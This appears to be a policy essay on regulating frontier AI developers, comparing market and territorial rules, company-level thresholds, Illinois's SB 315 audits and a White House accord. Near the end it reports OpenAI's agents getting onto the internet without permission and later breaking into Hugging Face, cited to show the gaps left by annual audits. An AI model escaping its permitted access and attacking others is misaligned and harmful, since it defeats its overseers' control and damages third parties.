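A government can regulate developers that work on its territory or anyone who sells there. The EU's AI Act takes the second approach for general-purpose models. It applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and requires most providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU.

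| Situation | Rule based on where development happens | Rule based on where the model is sold |
|---|---|---|
| A developer moves its training abroad but keeps selling at home | Stops applying to the training | Still applies |
| A foreign company offers a hosted model | Doesn't apply | Applies, and the authority can fine the company or restrict access |
| A developer trains at home and uses the model only internally | Applies | Generally doesn't apply |
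| A foreign company publishes weights | Doesn't apply | May apply, but can't retrieve the copies |

A market rule can affect training by requiring developers to explain how they trained a model before they can sell it. Developers then have a reason to keep good records from the start, even if they train the model in another country. But like other checks at release, a market rule comes too late to prevent a theft during training.

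The authority's leverage also depends on how much the developer wants to sell in its market. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. Europeans couldn't lawfully use those models under Meta's licence, but Meta went on developing them. A market rule may have protected European users from those models, but it gave the EU no control over how Meta trained them or who used them elsewhere.

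Koonin (2026), a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, similarly thinks governments can feasibly regulate domestic use of AI, but that development at the global frontier is much harder to control because compliance is difficult to verify. This is a good objection to relying on one country's rules to stop dangerous development everywhere. It is less persuasive against rules for American developers, since most of the largest known data centres are in the United States.

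The two approaches can be combined. A government could impose security and notice requirements on anyone training a model within its borders, and testing and reporting requirements on anyone selling one there. A developer that moved its training abroad would escape the security and notice requirements, but would still have to meet the testing and reporting requirements if it sold in that country.

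### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies at the frontier instead of deciding model by model which ones the law covers. Their sample text applies to a company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to do so in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

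The company still has to meet a threshold, but only once a year. After that, its duties continue whether or not it develops a new model. It might have to report regularly on dangerous abilities found in any system it was training, storing or using. It would also report major decisions between these reports, whether it called them a new model, an update or a new training method.

Attaching conditions to the company avoids an argument about when a modified model becomes a new one. It also covers dangers that don't come from a single model. For example, a company might fail to screen an employee who later sabotages its security, or let a foreign government steal a valuable training technique. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a capable autonomous model with no dangerous knowledge of biology working with a weaker model that has it. Testing each model alone could miss what they can do together.

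Some writers compare AI developers with banks, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky, whereas a drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does later. A hosted model is closer to the bank's product on this point, since the developer can change its filters or connect it to new tools at any time. The comparison doesn't work for published weights, which the developer no longer controls.

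A spending threshold also doesn't depend on what the developer finds, so a developer can't avoid the law by not looking for dangerous abilities. A harsh penalty for bad findings could still discourage it from looking, as in the model by Figueroa and colleagues.

The proposal leaves open how strict the duties should be, from public reports to the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive. Lawfare describes another version that the executive branch was considering. Under it, every frontier developer would have to obey the rules of a self-regulatory organisation, which could enforce them directly. A developer could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court.

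### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois has come closest to this approach with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It is the only one of the three main state laws to require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Large developers must be audited every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, if that is later.

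The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines the two kinds of threshold. The bill text uses California's thresholds for a large developer, 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue, and counts affiliates' revenue. Once a company qualifies, many of its duties continue whether or not it releases anything. As in California, it must follow a published safety framework and report regularly on the risks of internal use. It must also review the framework at least once a year.

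The auditor must have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The auditor's report must describe any serious departures from the law and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

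From January 2027, the Illinois bill requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement with the state before building, releasing or running a frontier model there. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* confirms that the requirement applies even if only some of the activity takes place in Illinois. A company could therefore train a model in Texas and still have to file if it served customers in Chicago. Since developers normally offer the same model across the country, one state's audit could benefit people in all the others.

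The penalties are small for companies of this size. Operating without the statement costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. A developer that fails to have an audit or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, $3 million is 0.006 per cent of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent would be $1.5 billion. A company might lose more from customers leaving after a bad audit than from the fine.

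A more basic limit is that the audit checks compliance with the law, which largely means following a framework the developer wrote. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. Under SB 315, a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, and the next auditor would then check compliance with the weaker version. A legislature could prevent this by setting a few minimum requirements that no framework may drop.

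### The White House accord

The federal government has a version of the same idea that lacks legal force. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor and have independent board members oversee the process. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

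Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review notes that it has no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. The accord also doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor or require companies to publish audit results. SB 315 addresses each of these points, though modestly. The accord's text leaves room for legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

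The accord might have some indirect legal effect. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that broke its public promises. That would be most useful against a company that falsely claimed to have been audited, and less useful against one that chose a lenient auditor or announced it was leaving the accord. Cato also complains that the accord sets no limits on what the government may do to a signatory, so companies can't tell whether a good audit would protect them from something like the Fable 5 order.

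The accord covers only its signatories. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. A new laboratory would have no duty to join. Illinois can at least apply the same rule to every company that meets its thresholds.

### New laboratories, spin-offs and the months between audits

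A law that covers only large companies can miss a new one. A laboratory with rich investors could train a powerful model before it had any customers, and so have too little revenue to count as large in Illinois. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover that laboratory if it planned to spend more than $1 billion, but would still miss a company that found a much cheaper way to train such a model.

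Illinois also covers fast-growing companies after a delay, because it looks at revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer whose revenue for the year passed $500 million in June 2028 would qualify the following January. Its audit duty would begin around 1 April 2029, nine months after it passed the threshold. A law could shorten the delay by counting planned spending or the last four quarters' revenue.

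Companies might also split themselves up to stay below a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that there are so few frontier developers that an attempt by one of them would be obvious. Illinois counts the revenue of any company under common control. That should cover a subsidiary created to avoid the law, but an independent company started by former employees would not be covered until it met the threshold itself.

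Annual audits also leave long gaps. OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet without permission a little over six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. An inspection on one random day a year would have had about a one-in-eight chance of falling within that period. A later audit might have found evidence in the company's records, but only after the attack.

Illinois fills part of the gap by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers must also let employees raise concerns anonymously and update those employees each month on the company's response. But the state's definition of an incident is nearly as narrow as California's, so an early warning may not count. The auditor could test the systems that have to work when the auditor isn't there, for example by setting off a false alarm and timing how long staff take to stop the run.

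The hardest case is a dangerous model from a company well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities became widespread, and that they have no good answer. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international agreement. Ball and Ramakrishnan would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defence. This protection would help even if the attacker used a model from a company unknown to regulators.
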